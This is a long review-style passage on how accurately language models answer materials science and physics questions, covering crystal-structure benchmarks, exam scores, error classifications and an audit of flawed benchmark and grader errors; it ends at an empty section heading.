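In a body-centred cell, one answer can put carbon on the face centres and another can put it on the edge midpoints, and both are right even with the same origin. The atom at the centre of the cell is identical to the corner atoms, so every point has the same surroundings as the point half a cell away in all three directions. That shift moves a face centre onto an edge midpoint. In strontium titanate, the two statements would contradict each other if they used the same origin.

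### Tests on cell dimensions and particle size

Several groups have tested models on crystal structures, though mostly through numbers that describe the whole cell. For their stress test, Polat, Kurban and colleagues built a dataset called xCrysAlloys, which contains silver, gold and eight compounds, including strontium titanate, but no alloys despite its name. They cut balls of atoms with radii of 0.7 to 1.0 nanometres from each crystal and drew every ball from ten directions. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini.

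In one task the models received examples of the same material at three sizes, along with the atom coordinates of a ball of the fourth size. They had to state the ball's number of atoms, its volume, its density and three lengths, *a*, *b* and *c*. For strontium titanate the average error in *a* was 15.6% at the smallest size and about 7% at the others. Polat and colleagues call these lengths lattice parameters, but in the first version of their paper they define *abc* as the volume of the supercell, the larger block of repeated cells, and list the primitive cell separately. The lengths therefore seem to measure the box around the ball. The averages are also sensitive to a few extreme answers. For the largest gold ball, the mean error in volume was 584%.

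In the other task, the models had to give a material's primitive cell, the smallest block that repeats, without seeing any examples of that material. For strontium titanate, the average error in the first edge ranged from 1.5% to 11.8%, depending on the size of the ball, and the angles were almost perfect. For molybdenum disulfide, the edges were right to within 0.04% at three of the four sizes. Such a small average error across nine models suggests that they recognised the compound and wrote down the textbook value. Polat and colleagues also conclude that the models relied on memorised numbers.

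The largest errors in this task look like another clash of conventions. A crystallographer can describe silver with a cube of edge *a* that contains four atoms, or with a slanted primitive cell that contains one, with edges of *a*/√2 and angles of 60°. Giving the cube when the question asks for the primitive cell overstates each edge by 41% and each angle by 30°. Nearly every model did worst on lead sulfide, which can be described with the same two cell shapes. Its average errors were about 40% in the edges and 22° to 25° in the angles. For silver they were 10.5% and 7.5° at three of the four sizes. If a quarter of the answers had given the cube and the rest had been perfect, the averages would have been 10.4% and 7.5°. Polat and colleagues attribute the lead sulfide result to "inconsistent or arbitrary lattice parameters", but much of the error is consistent with answers that correctly described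 the cube instead of the primitive cell.

The dataset's own cells are also inconsistent. Its picture of "primitive" cells shows one atom for silver but 30 for hematite (an iron oxide), whose smallest repeating cell has 10. It shows 24 atoms for titanium dioxide, but the usual cell of anatase, the form named in the paper, has 12.

Polat and colleagues also combined the results into two scores. Physical-law compliance compares the density and the ratios of the cell's edges with the reference values. Values within 10% get full marks, and values within 25% get half marks. This score was 0.77 out of 1 for strontium titanate and 0.46 for titanium dioxide. For the hallucination score, higher is worse. A number more than 25% off counts as 1, and a number within 10% counts as 0. This score was 0.28 for strontium titanate and 0.53 for lead sulfide. "Hallucination" here means a large numerical error,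 whether or not the model sounded sure.

According to the paper's abstract, the hallucination score also covers invalid space groups, but the published formula includes only numerical properties. Polat and colleagues define a separate measure for matching space groups but report no results for it. A model that mixed up the two descriptions of strontium titanate would still get the cell edges, their ratios and the density right, so the mistake would not affect either score.

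In *SCALAR*, Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) moved on to larger particles, with radii of 10 to 30 ångströms and up to 18,123 atoms. Ten models received a file describing the unit cell and had to predict the density, volume and average nearest-neighbour distance of a particle of a given size. The researchers asked each question five times. The study counts a prediction as a hallucination if it breaks a physical limit, as a negative density does, or conflicts with the model's other answers to the same question. Consistency measures how much the five answers vary. The reasoning score compares the predicted changes from one size to another with the true changes, and is highest when the two rise and fall together.

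| No examples in the prompt, familiar sizes | Hallucination (lower is better) | Consistency (lower is better) | Reasoning (higher is better) | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.135 | 1.229 | 0.282 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.153 | 2.716 | 0.250 | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.206 | 2.240 | 0.279 | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.652 | 3.826 | 0.221 | 0.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.763 | 1.443 | 0.170 | 0.4% |

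The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.763 does not mean that 76% of Claude 3 Haiku's answers were hallucinations. A perfect reasoning score is 0.301. GPT-5 Mini's 0.282 converts to 0.91 out of 1, and Claude 3 Haiku's 0.170 converts to 0.48. The better models therefore reasoned well about how a particle's properties change as it grows.

Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, had the worst hallucination score of the ten models but the second-best consistency, so asking it again would have produced much the same wrong number. Including three worked examples in the prompt cut its hallucination score to 0.316 and GPT-5 Mini's to 0.066. Giving the models three examples and asking them to reason step by step reduced errors in all ten but made some less consistent.

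Polat and colleagues' table does not support their claim that hallucination rises sharply at sizes outside the range of the examples. GPT-5 Mini's hallucination score rose from 0.135 to 0.166, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell slightly. Grok 4.1 Fast's results also need caution. With one example, it had the lowest hallucination score of all, 0.013, but 94% of its answers were unreadable.

In a reverse task, the models had to pick the right crystal from a list, given a particle's properties. With three candidates, Grok 4.1 Fast chose correctly 81% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 33%, which is no better than guessing. With five candidates, their accuracy fell to 75% and 24%, respectively.

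Only the nearest-neighbour distance in this test depends directly on where the atoms are, and even that would not reveal the error in the mixed description of strontium titanate. In the real crystal, the nearest neighbours of titanium and oxygen are 1.95 Å away, and those of strontium are 2.76 Å away. Swapping the two metals swaps their distances, so the average stays the same.

### Tests on symmetry

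Symmetry relates more directly to atom positions, because a crystal's space group limits where atoms can sit. In *Predicting Space Groups of Double Perovskites by LLM with Dynamic Few-Shot Learning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to predict a compound's space group from its formula. Double perovskites have the formula A₂BB′X₆, in which two metals, B and B′, share the sites that titanium alone occupies in strontium titanate. The two metals may alternate in all three directions, form layers or form columns, and each arrangement allows different space groups.

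The dataset contained 3,528 compounds in 19 space groups. For each question, the researchers' software found five similar compounds with known space groups, each from a different group, and gave them to the model with numerical comparisons and rules for weighing them. The model then ranked three candidates.

| Half the data available as examples | First choice correct | Correct group among the three |
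|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, full method | 42.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini without the similar compounds | 22.1% | 54.2% |
| CrabNet, a network trained on chemical formulas | 43.2% | 65.5% |

The second row is closer to an ordinary chatbot question, and there the model's first choice was wrong almost four times in five. Park, Lee and colleagues made the test deliberately hard. Two space groups make up 72% of the dataset, so they allowed at most 30 test compounds from any one group to prevent a model from scoring well by always naming the common ones. On the 17 rarer groups, the full method beat CrabNet by about three percentage points.

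More examples did not always help. With 80% of the data available, the correct group was among the model's three candidates more often, but its first choice was right only 41.5% of the time, while CrabNet improved to 46.7%. The model's rules cautioned against the two common groups, and it sometimes moved a correct common group down the list.

The reference answer for each formula was the lowest-energy entry, which is not always the structure seen under ordinary laboratory conditions. Strontium titanate, for example, is cubic at room temperature but changes to a less symmetric form below about 105 K. Even the correct space group can leave some atomic positions undetermined. In the most symmetric double perovskites, symmetry fixes the positions of the metal atoms, but the X atoms can sit at different points along the line between B and B′. An answer can therefore name the right space group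 and still get both the B–X and B′–X bond lengths wrong.

Newer models do well when they are given the atom positions. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models*, gave 17 models the exact coordinates of 210 crystals as text and asked for the crystal system, one of seven broad families such as cubic or tetragonal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right in 91.9% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 91.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 79.0%. The three scored between 69% and 75% from pictures of the same crystals. Coordinates corrected 45 of Opus 5.5's answers but made 24 correct ones wrong.

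A model can name the correct family without using the atom positions, since the lattice parameters alone are enough to identify it in 140 of the 210 cases. A smaller follow-up tested Sonnet 5.5 on 112 sets of imperfect coordinates, half of them from crystals in which the researchers had displaced atoms. Sonnet 5.5 scored 42% when given only the lattice parameters and 75% when also given the best reconstruction of the positions. It evidently used the coordinates, but they were in the prompt, so it did not have to recall where the atoms belong.

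### Tests on the positions themselves

The AtomWorld benchmark grades atom positions directly. In the 2026 version, Lv and colleagues gave models a crystal file and one of ten kinds of instruction, such as adding an atom at a stated point, inserting one between two others or rotating a group of atoms. Each kind had 250 questions. A program aligned the model's crystal with the correct one before comparing them, so a different choice of origin should not count as an error. Both correct descriptions of strontium titanate would therefore pass, and the mixture would fail.

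Claude Opus 4.6 generally did best among models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models were good at adding, removing and swapping atoms, but none succeeded in more than 12% of the rotations. The geometry itself is difficult, not just the file format. When Lv and colleagues reduced the task to just two points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.005 Å when moving one point towards another, but 16 Å when rotating a point.

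The comparison allows an atom to be up to 0.5 Å out of place. This tolerance distinguishes a face centre from an edge midpoint, but it would miss many smaller displacements that matter, such as the titanium shift of about 0.1 Å that gives barium titanate its built-in polarisation.

These instructions specify where each atom should go, so they test geometry more than knowledge. The benchmark tests knowledge more directly by asking models to write out standard structures, such as perovskite, from memory. OpenAI's o3 made no mistakes on this task, while Llama-3 70B got nothing right. A strong model can therefore usually produce a correct file for a common structure. The result does not show whether the same model would place the atoms correctly in a sentence, where it can write "on the edges" without stating which origin it is using.

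Only one of these tests used prose. Lv and colleagues compared 600 true crystal descriptions with copies containing one sentence borrowed from another crystal's description. They scored each version by the probability a model assigned to it, which they could measure only for open models. The gap between the scores of true and false descriptions was 0.77 standard deviations for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.14 for the largest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the largest model would score a randomly chosen true description above a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. The error in the constructed answer about strontium titanate is probably harder to detect, because a borrowed sentence may name different elements and bond lengths, while that answer only replaces "centres of the cell's faces" with "midpoints of the cell's edges".

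## How often do models answer materials questions wrongly, and with which errors?

GPT-4 got 37% of a set of materials exam questions wrong in 2023, and the best models of 2024 got 16% wrong on almost the same set. Both figures are for final answers, which were mostly letters or numbers. Graders seldom checked the explanations, where direction errors and site errors usually appear, so exam scores are only indirect evidence of how common those errors are.

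### GPT-4's exam results in 2023

*MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023) contains 650 questions from the Graduate Aptitude Test in Engineering, India's national entrance exam for master's and doctoral courses. Of these, 284 are ordinary multiple-choice questions, 70 require matching the items in two lists, 68 require a calculation but offer four possible answers, and 228 require a number with no options given.

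GPT-4 scored 61.4% with a plain prompt and 62.6% when told to explain every step. GPT-3.5 scored about 38% with either prompt, and Meta's open model Llama 2 70B scored 24%. When it explained its steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of the matching questions and 77% of the multiple-choice ones, but only 39% of those that required a number and gave no options. It would have scored above the average student but below the exam's cut-off. In the 2021 metallurgy paper, for example, it earned 42.9 marks, while the average student earned 28.7 and the cut-off was 48.5.

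GPT-4's totals for the two prompts differed by only eight correct answers, but its results differed on 124 questions, or 19% of the set. It got 66 questions right only when it explained its steps, and 58 right only when it didn't. Some of these differences were due to chance, because Zaki and colleagues used a setting that lets a model's wording vary between runs.

GPT-4 got 243 questions wrong while explaining its steps. About 72% of these wrong answers contained a conceptual error, meaning that the model recalled the wrong concept, equation or fact, or made one up. The other 28% contained only a computational error, which is a mistake in the arithmetic. The split depends partly on the mix of questions. Multiple-choice and matching questions need no calculation, so all 70 mistakes on them were conceptual. On the questions that did need a calculation, about 60% of the wrong answers contained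 a conceptual error.

Some of the conceptual errors involved crystal geometry. One question described a material that expands equally in two directions when heated and differently in the third. Its volume expansion coefficient is twice the in-plane coefficient plus the perpendicular one, but GPT-4 doubled the perpendicular one instead. In another answer, GPT-4 assumed that a crystal's lattice parameter equals the diameter of its atoms. That is true only if the atoms touch along the cell edge. In room-temperature iron, they touch along the cell's long diagonal, and the lattice parameter is 15% larger than the diameter.

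The study also had a category for grounding errors, in which a model knows the right concept but applies it wrongly, for example by leaving a temperature in Celsius when the formula needs kelvins. Zaki and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4's step-by-step answers. Yet using a lattice parameter as a diameter also fits their definition, because it puts the wrong value into an equation. In *Are LLMs Ready for Real-World Materials Discovery?*, Miret and Krishnan (2024), the second of whom worked on both papers, described GPT-4's numerical failures on this exam as that kind of problem: wrong substitutions, wrong unit conversions and missing constants. Evidently, the same wrong answer can be classified as either a gap in knowledge or a failure to apply it.

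Accuracy also varied by topic. GPT-4 missed about 60% of the questions on mechanical behaviour and on electrical properties, and about 40% of those on atomic structure, which covers crystal structures, diffraction and defects. It made no mistakes on questions about methods of testing materials.

### What GPT-4 wrote in its explanations

Miret and Krishnan printed ten of GPT-4's wrong answers, most of them with detailed reasoning. One answer, about edge dislocations, gets a direction backwards. An edge dislocation is a line inside a crystal where an extra sheet of atoms ends, which squeezes the crystal on one side of the line and stretches it on the other. GPT-4 wrote that vacancies (empty sites) are attracted to the stretched side. The reference answer implies that they go to the squeezed side, where a missing atom relieves the pressure. Earlier in the same answer, GPT-4 had correctly stated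 that oversized atoms go to the stretched side, and the same reasoning puts vacancies on the squeezed side.

GPT-4 had to identify the false statement among four, and it misjudged two of them. It rejected a true statement about vacancies and accepted the false one about how spherical defects respond to shear stress. These two errors count as one wrong answer on the exam.

GPT-4 matched three ways of loading a crack with their names, as the reference answer does, but then chose the letter of an option in which two of the names were swapped. The answer counts as wrong on the exam, although the explanation was right.

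Two of the ten answers misread crystal symmetry. GPT-4 claimed that crystals of the class 2/m have no centre of symmetry. The symbol itself shows that they do. The "2" stands for a half-turn, which takes a point (x, y, z) to (−x, y, −z), and the "m" for a mirror that then takes it to (−x, −y, −z), the same distance from the centre on the opposite side. The other question asked for the first three X-ray reflections of iron. GPT-4 correctly stated that the three indices of a reflection must add up to an even number in a body-centred cubic crystal, and then listed (100), whose indices add up to 1. (The reference answer has a flaw of its own, since it skips the reflection (211).)

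GPT-4 also got arithmetic wrong. In an electrochemistry problem, it wrote out a product and gave the result as 1.931, but the product is actually 11.92. Miret and Krishnan chose the ten answers to illustrate failures, so the mix of errors in them doesn't show how often each type occurs.

### The same exam with newer models

Bajan and Lambard (2025), in *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science*, repeated the exam with 15 models available in mid-2024. They dropped six questions that were duplicates or lacked information, then asked each of the remaining 644 three times, keeping the randomness of the models' wording as low as possible. GPT-4o marked the roughly 37,000 answers.

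| Correct answers | GPT-4, explaining steps (2023) | GPT-4 (rerun) | GPT-4o (rerun) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 92.9% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Multiple choice | 77.1% | 75.5% | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Calculation with options | 50.0% | 51.0% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Calculation without options | 39.0% | 37.1% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| All questions | 62.6% | 60.8% | 83.8% | 83.9% |

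GPT-4 scored about the same in both studies, which suggests that the studies are comparable and that the newer models were better at this exam. The newer models may have benefited from exposure to the material, since the official answer keys are online and Zaki and colleagues had published their questions. At the low end, the small model Llama 2 7B scored 19.7%, barely above the 16.3% expected from random guessing.

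The biggest gains came in calculation, but errors of knowledge also fell. GPT-4 missed 70 of the questions that need no calculation, where every mistake is conceptual by definition, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed about 35. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got about one in ten of these questions wrong, even though the right answer was among the options.

A model can choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question and still explain it wrongly, as several Llama 2 7B answers printed by Bajan and Lambard show. Asked what hydrogen bonds are stronger than, it correctly chose van der Waals bonds but then reversed the comparison, explaining that hydrogen bonds are "weaker than van der Waals bonds". Asked what happens to mercury on cooling to 3 K, it chose the letter for the correct option, "conductor to superconductor", but wrote that mercury becomes an insulator and gave a mechanism for this. In a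 third case, it calculated 3,670 volts and then chose the correct option, 1.36 millivolts.

Bajan and Lambard decided to count answers with the right letter but faulty reasoning as correct, on the grounds that an examiner would look only at the letter. But their final instructions to GPT-4o also required sound reasoning. It is therefore unclear how many of these answers passed, and the scores reflect some mix of correct letters and sound explanations.

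### Long answers and yes/no answers

The 2025 MSQA benchmark, the source of the polysarcosine answer, tests explanations more directly. Cheung and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from the abstracts of 3,000 research papers. Three models drafted answers from the papers' methods or results sections, and GPT-4o merged the drafts into reference answers of about 150 words. Each of the 1,757 questions also has a companion yes-or-no question, and yes and no are almost equally common as answers.

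GPT-4o then graded the long answers of ten models as correct, mostly correct or incorrect. A "mostly correct" answer has the main idea or the right conclusion but may omit minor details or contain slight inaccuracies. The published accuracy counts both correct and mostly correct answers as right. A keyword search graded the yes/no answers. The results for the three commercial models were as follows.

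| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer: correct | 9.2% | 17.3% | 24.7% |
| Long answer: mostly correct | 57.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Long answer: published accuracy | 66.35% | 77.63% | 84.84% |
| Yes/no, answering directly | 68.58% | 72.85% | 65.05% |
| Yes/no, reasoning first | 70.18% | 71.54% | 71.37% |

The abstract gives Grok-3's long-answer score as 84.5%, but the figure in the table matches the counts of 363 correct and 885 mostly correct answers out of 1,471. The counts also show that the commercial models' long-answer scores cover 1,471 questions rather than 1,757.

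The four open models, all with about eight billion parameters or fewer, did worse. The best of them on long answers, a version of Llama 3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 60.5%, though only 37 of its 1,757 answers were fully correct. Three models specially trained in chemistry or materials scored between 0.2% and 19.5%, probably because that training had left them poor at writing general answers. When Cheung and colleagues supplied passages from the source papers, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 51.3% to 87.5%. This is closer to a reading test, because the reference answers came from the same papers.

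Grok-3 was the best of the three commercial models on long answers and the worst on direct yes/no questions. Its 65% is also less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss would score 50%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2s − 1. By this estimate Grok-3 knew 30% of the answers, Claude 37% and Gemini 46%. The formula is crude, since a model can also hold a firm but false belief, which would make it do worse than guessing.

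The lenient grading of the long answers probably explains much of the gap. Most of the answers that passed were only "mostly correct", and on the stricter standard Grok-3's score falls to 24.7%. The yes/no questions also test narrower points. For example, one long question asks how clumps of a light-emitting compound change as the liquid around them shrinks to microscopic size. The matching yes/no question asks whether the clumps become denser because solubility is enhanced below a micrometre. A long answer could pass by describing the general trend without mentioning solubility, which the yes/no question tests directly.

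The form of the reply may matter too. Reasoning before answering raised Grok-3's yes/no score by six points but lowered Gemini's by one. It usually lowered the open models' scores, and Cheung and colleagues found that false intermediate steps were the cause. Separating these explanations would require checking whether each long answer contains the claim in its companion question and gets it right. Until then, the yes/no score better shows how far a model can be trusted on a single specific claim, while the long-answer score better shows whether it gets the general picture right.

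Cheung and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the wrong answers they read. Some models admitted that they did not know. Others answered only part of the question. For example, one model described the band structure of a solar-cell material but ignored the part about defects. Others stated false facts, such as the polysarcosine answer and one model's claim that the solid electrolyte Li₄SnS₄ is an anode material. Only the false facts can be confident errors, and the paper gives no count for any of the patterns.

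The paper breaks down one model's scores by topic, but apparently under the wrong name. The breakdown is labelled Qwen-2.5-7B, but multiplying each topic's score by its number of questions and adding the results gives 815 right answers. That matches the total for Phi-4-mini, another small model, while Qwen's total was 901. Whichever model it was, it did best on questions about the links between structure and properties (49%) and worst on questions about the properties themselves (36%).

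### Textbook problems

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) returned to questions with exact answers in *MatSciBench*, a set of 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks. Each answer is a number or a formula. A typical problem is to find the minimum yield strength of a spring steel, given its stiffness and the energy it must store. Of the problems, 315 include an image.

On the 1,025 text-only problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.2% and GPT-5 scored 75.0%, a difference of two questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.5%. The best models in 2025 therefore got about a quarter of these textbook problems wrong. GPT-5 scored highest on the problems with images, but got only 53.0%.

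Zhang and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the reference answer. This allows for rounding, but it also means some direction errors are marked correct. In the silicon-germanium film, for example, getting the sign backwards makes the alloy's natural lattice parameter only 1.6% too small, so the answer would get full marks. A question about the film's strain would reveal the mistake, because the strain would have the wrong sign.

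Researchers examined wrong answers by hand and defined five categories of error. A language model then sorted the wrong answers to text-only problems from the five models that do not reason at length before replying. The most serious weaknesses were gaps in domain knowledge, calculation errors and misunderstandings of the problem. The other two categories were flawed solution strategies and hallucinated content, and hallucination was less common than the three main weaknesses.

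That low ranking for hallucination is weak evidence that models rarely invent facts. If a model writes that chromium shrinks the lattice of corundum, one grader could call it a knowledge gap and another a hallucination. The sorting also recorded only the earliest error in each solution, and only in solutions with a wrong final answer, so it missed false remarks that didn't affect the result.

For problems with images, Zhang and colleagues used a different set of categories and sorted 781 errors.

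| Error on problems with images | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading data from the image | 68.9% |
| Domain knowledge | 16.9% |
| Calculation | 6.9% |
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 4.1% |
| Understanding the problem | 3.2% |

About 85% of the errors on phase diagrams and property plots came from misreading data in the image, mainly temperatures, axis values and curved boundaries. Models correctly answered 31% of the problems with property plots and 50% of those with pictures of crystal structures.

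Python code helped four of the five models that don't reason at length, and it reduced numerical errors in all five. Asking them to review their own work did not help, because together they changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and only 233 wrong answers to right ones. In 70% of the changes from right to wrong, the model had found fault with something correct.

### Answering once and answering every time

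GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer models have done well on some materials tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the crystal system correctly 92% of the time when the prompt included the atom coordinates. Such scores usually come from one attempt per question, but a model that is right on one attempt may be wrong on the next.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's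 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four questions in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. Someone who asks such a model ten questions about a material has about a 74% chance of getting ten right answers.

The five best models also got every family right at least some of the time, so their failures were lapses rather than fixed gaps in ability. Repeating a question can expose a lapse, but it is less useful against a consistent error, such as those in the policy experiment, where models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. It is unknown whether lapses or consistent errors are more common in materials science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total varied by only about one question across Bajan and Lambard's three runs, but a steady total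 can hide changes in which questions a model gets right, as GPT-4's 124 changed results show.

The rates do not apply to questions about dopants and lattices. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and none of its questions required specialist knowledge.

### From wrong answers to false sentences

None of these benchmarks has a separate category for direction errors or site errors. Their categories describe the stage at which a solution failed, and a false claim about a lattice would fall into a different category in each.

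| Benchmark | Where a false lattice claim would go | Published share of that class |
|---|---|---|
| Zaki and colleagues | Conceptual error | 72% of GPT-4's wrong answers |
| Cheung and colleagues | Incorrect facts | No count |
| Zhang and colleagues, text-only | Domain knowledge or hallucination | Knowledge gaps among the most common, hallucination less so |
| Zhang and colleagues, images | Domain knowledge | 16.9% of errors |

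All of these classes are much broader than direction and site errors. The 72%, for example, includes wrong equations and swapped items in matching questions. The closest figure to a count of site errors is the 4.1% for spatial and geometric reasoning, about 32 errors, but that class covers any kind of geometry. Both Zaki and colleagues and Bajan and Lambard published the models' full answers, so a proper count is feasible, but someone would have to read all the answers, including those that chose the correct letter.

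Readers also cannot convert a per-question score into a rate of false statements. Suppose each of Grok-3's long answers makes eight separate claims, each with the same independent chance of being false. If the 15% of answers that GPT-4o marked incorrect are the only ones with a false claim, then the share of false claims is 1 − 0.85^(1/8), or about 2%. If every answer short of fully correct contains at least one, then 75% of answers do, and the share is 1 − 0.25^(1/8), or about 16%. The share could also be below 2%, because GPT-4o marked some answers down for leaving out a core concept.

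Real errors are not independent either. The polysarcosine answer stated the same trend several times, so one mistake produced several doubtful sentences. Exam and benchmark questions also differ from those people ask at work, which may be easier or may concern a compound that few papers mention.

A direct measurement requires someone to check the whole answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) did this in physics, labelling 237 full solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. It kept only questions that need several steps of physical reasoning and removed those that test factual recall. Whether chromium expands or shrinks a lattice is mostly a matter of recall, so even this more careful method would leave out many of the questions on which models get the direction of an effect wrong.

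## How many of the recorded errors are the models' own?

Reviewers at Yale University checked 250 physics answers that automatic graders had rejected. They attributed only 12 of the rejections to the model's own errors and the other 238 to faulty questions, reference answers or grading (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). Checks of chemistry and materials tests give mixed results, and in some checks about nine in ten recorded errors were the models' own.

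### Three sources of a wrong mark

An answer marked wrong is a model error if the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is false. It is a grader error if the model's answer is right but the grader fails to recognise it. For example, one question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and gave no credit.

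In a benchmark error, the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the reference answer is false. One question, about how long an electron took to reach a detector, included neither a distance nor a speed. The model's answer was that the time could not be determined, while the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. Another reference answer was −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative. Its author had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2.

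### The Yale audit

The audit covered six benchmarks whose questions all have a definite final answer. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (current research topics across physics).

For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The graders accepted an answer to 252 of the 502 questions. Physics PhD students reviewed the other 250, using the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI.

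| | Rejected answers | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Grader errors are most common in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use fixed rules to compare expressions.

Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and chose the same label in 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. In 22 cases, one student blamed the model and the other did not. Even if all 22 counted against the model, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 rejections.

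The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was stricter. One specialist checked each question, whatever the model had answered, and repaired any flaws if possible. The specialists found flaws in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and in 21 of the 56 CritPt questions they reviewed. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard spin conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The specialists recorded two model errors in CMT-Benchmark and five in CritPt.

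GPT-5.6-Sol scored much higher after the corrections. Its average over four attempts on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and its CMT-Benchmark score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its CritPt score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but most of that rise did not come from repairing questions. The 32.3% comes from another organisation's grading of all 70 questions. The Yale specialists had no access to the official answers and worked out their own. With those answers, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before any repairs.

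### What the higher scores mean

Most of the rise on HLE-Physics comes from removing questions. Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 flawed questions instead of repairing them, which cut the test from 202 questions to 116. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 right answers, and 95 out of 116 is 82%, so the score could have risen to 82% without any answer changing from wrong to right. The shortened test also favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because the graders had already accepted an answer from that model on 104 of the 116 remaining questions.

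Reviewers used the label "benchmark error" whenever the question or reference answer was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong. Ansari and colleagues write that the model was right in many of these cases, but they give no count. So of the 98 rejected answers in HLE-Physics, four were certainly right, eight were certainly wrong, and the other 86 could be either.

Repairing questions gives better evidence than dropping them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They found 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. On the text-only questions where the wording or the reference answer needed repair, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20% to 50%. Flaws in the test accounted for many of the recorded errors, but the models still got about half of the repaired questions wrong.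 Both models are older than GPT-5.6-Sol. The experts who repaired the questions also used model answers as part of their evidence, which may have biased some repairs towards the answers models tend to give.

The size of the model also matters. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored only 38.8% on the shortened HLE-Physics and 54.6% on the repaired CMT-Benchmark. Someone who runs a model of that size on their own computer should not assume that most of its recorded errors come from flaws in the test.

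Tools may also have helped GPT-5.6-Sol, which could use them on HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt but not on the other three benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked without tools throughout and reached 64.9% on the shortened HLE-Physics. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of tools.

The audit is hard to apply to materials answers mainly because it checked only final answers. A derivation can contain a false statement and still end with the right number, as in the exam answers where a model chose the right letter but explained it wrongly. Physics problems of this kind also test derivation, while questions about dopants mostly test recall.

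### Questions the model kept missing

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two acceptable answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Of those 45, 19 come from HLE-Physics.

In some cases the model did the physics correctly and then answered a slightly different question. One problem asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are counting numbers attached to diagrams in particle physics. All four attempts found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192.

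In other errors, the model overlooked a case that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question included the possibility that electrons cannot hop between sites. Electrons can still form pairs then, but the material cannot superconduct. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the material superconducts.

In the failure closest to a direction error, the model copied a minus sign from a published calculation of a related quantity in three of four attempts at one problem. The publication was correct, but the sign did not apply to the quantity in the question. Carrying "boron contracts the lattice" over from silicon to diamond is the same kind of mistake. In a CritPt problem, all four attempts left out a phase that can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. These examples come from a strong model answering audited questions, so it is hard to blame the test for the errors.

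### Chemistry and materials tests

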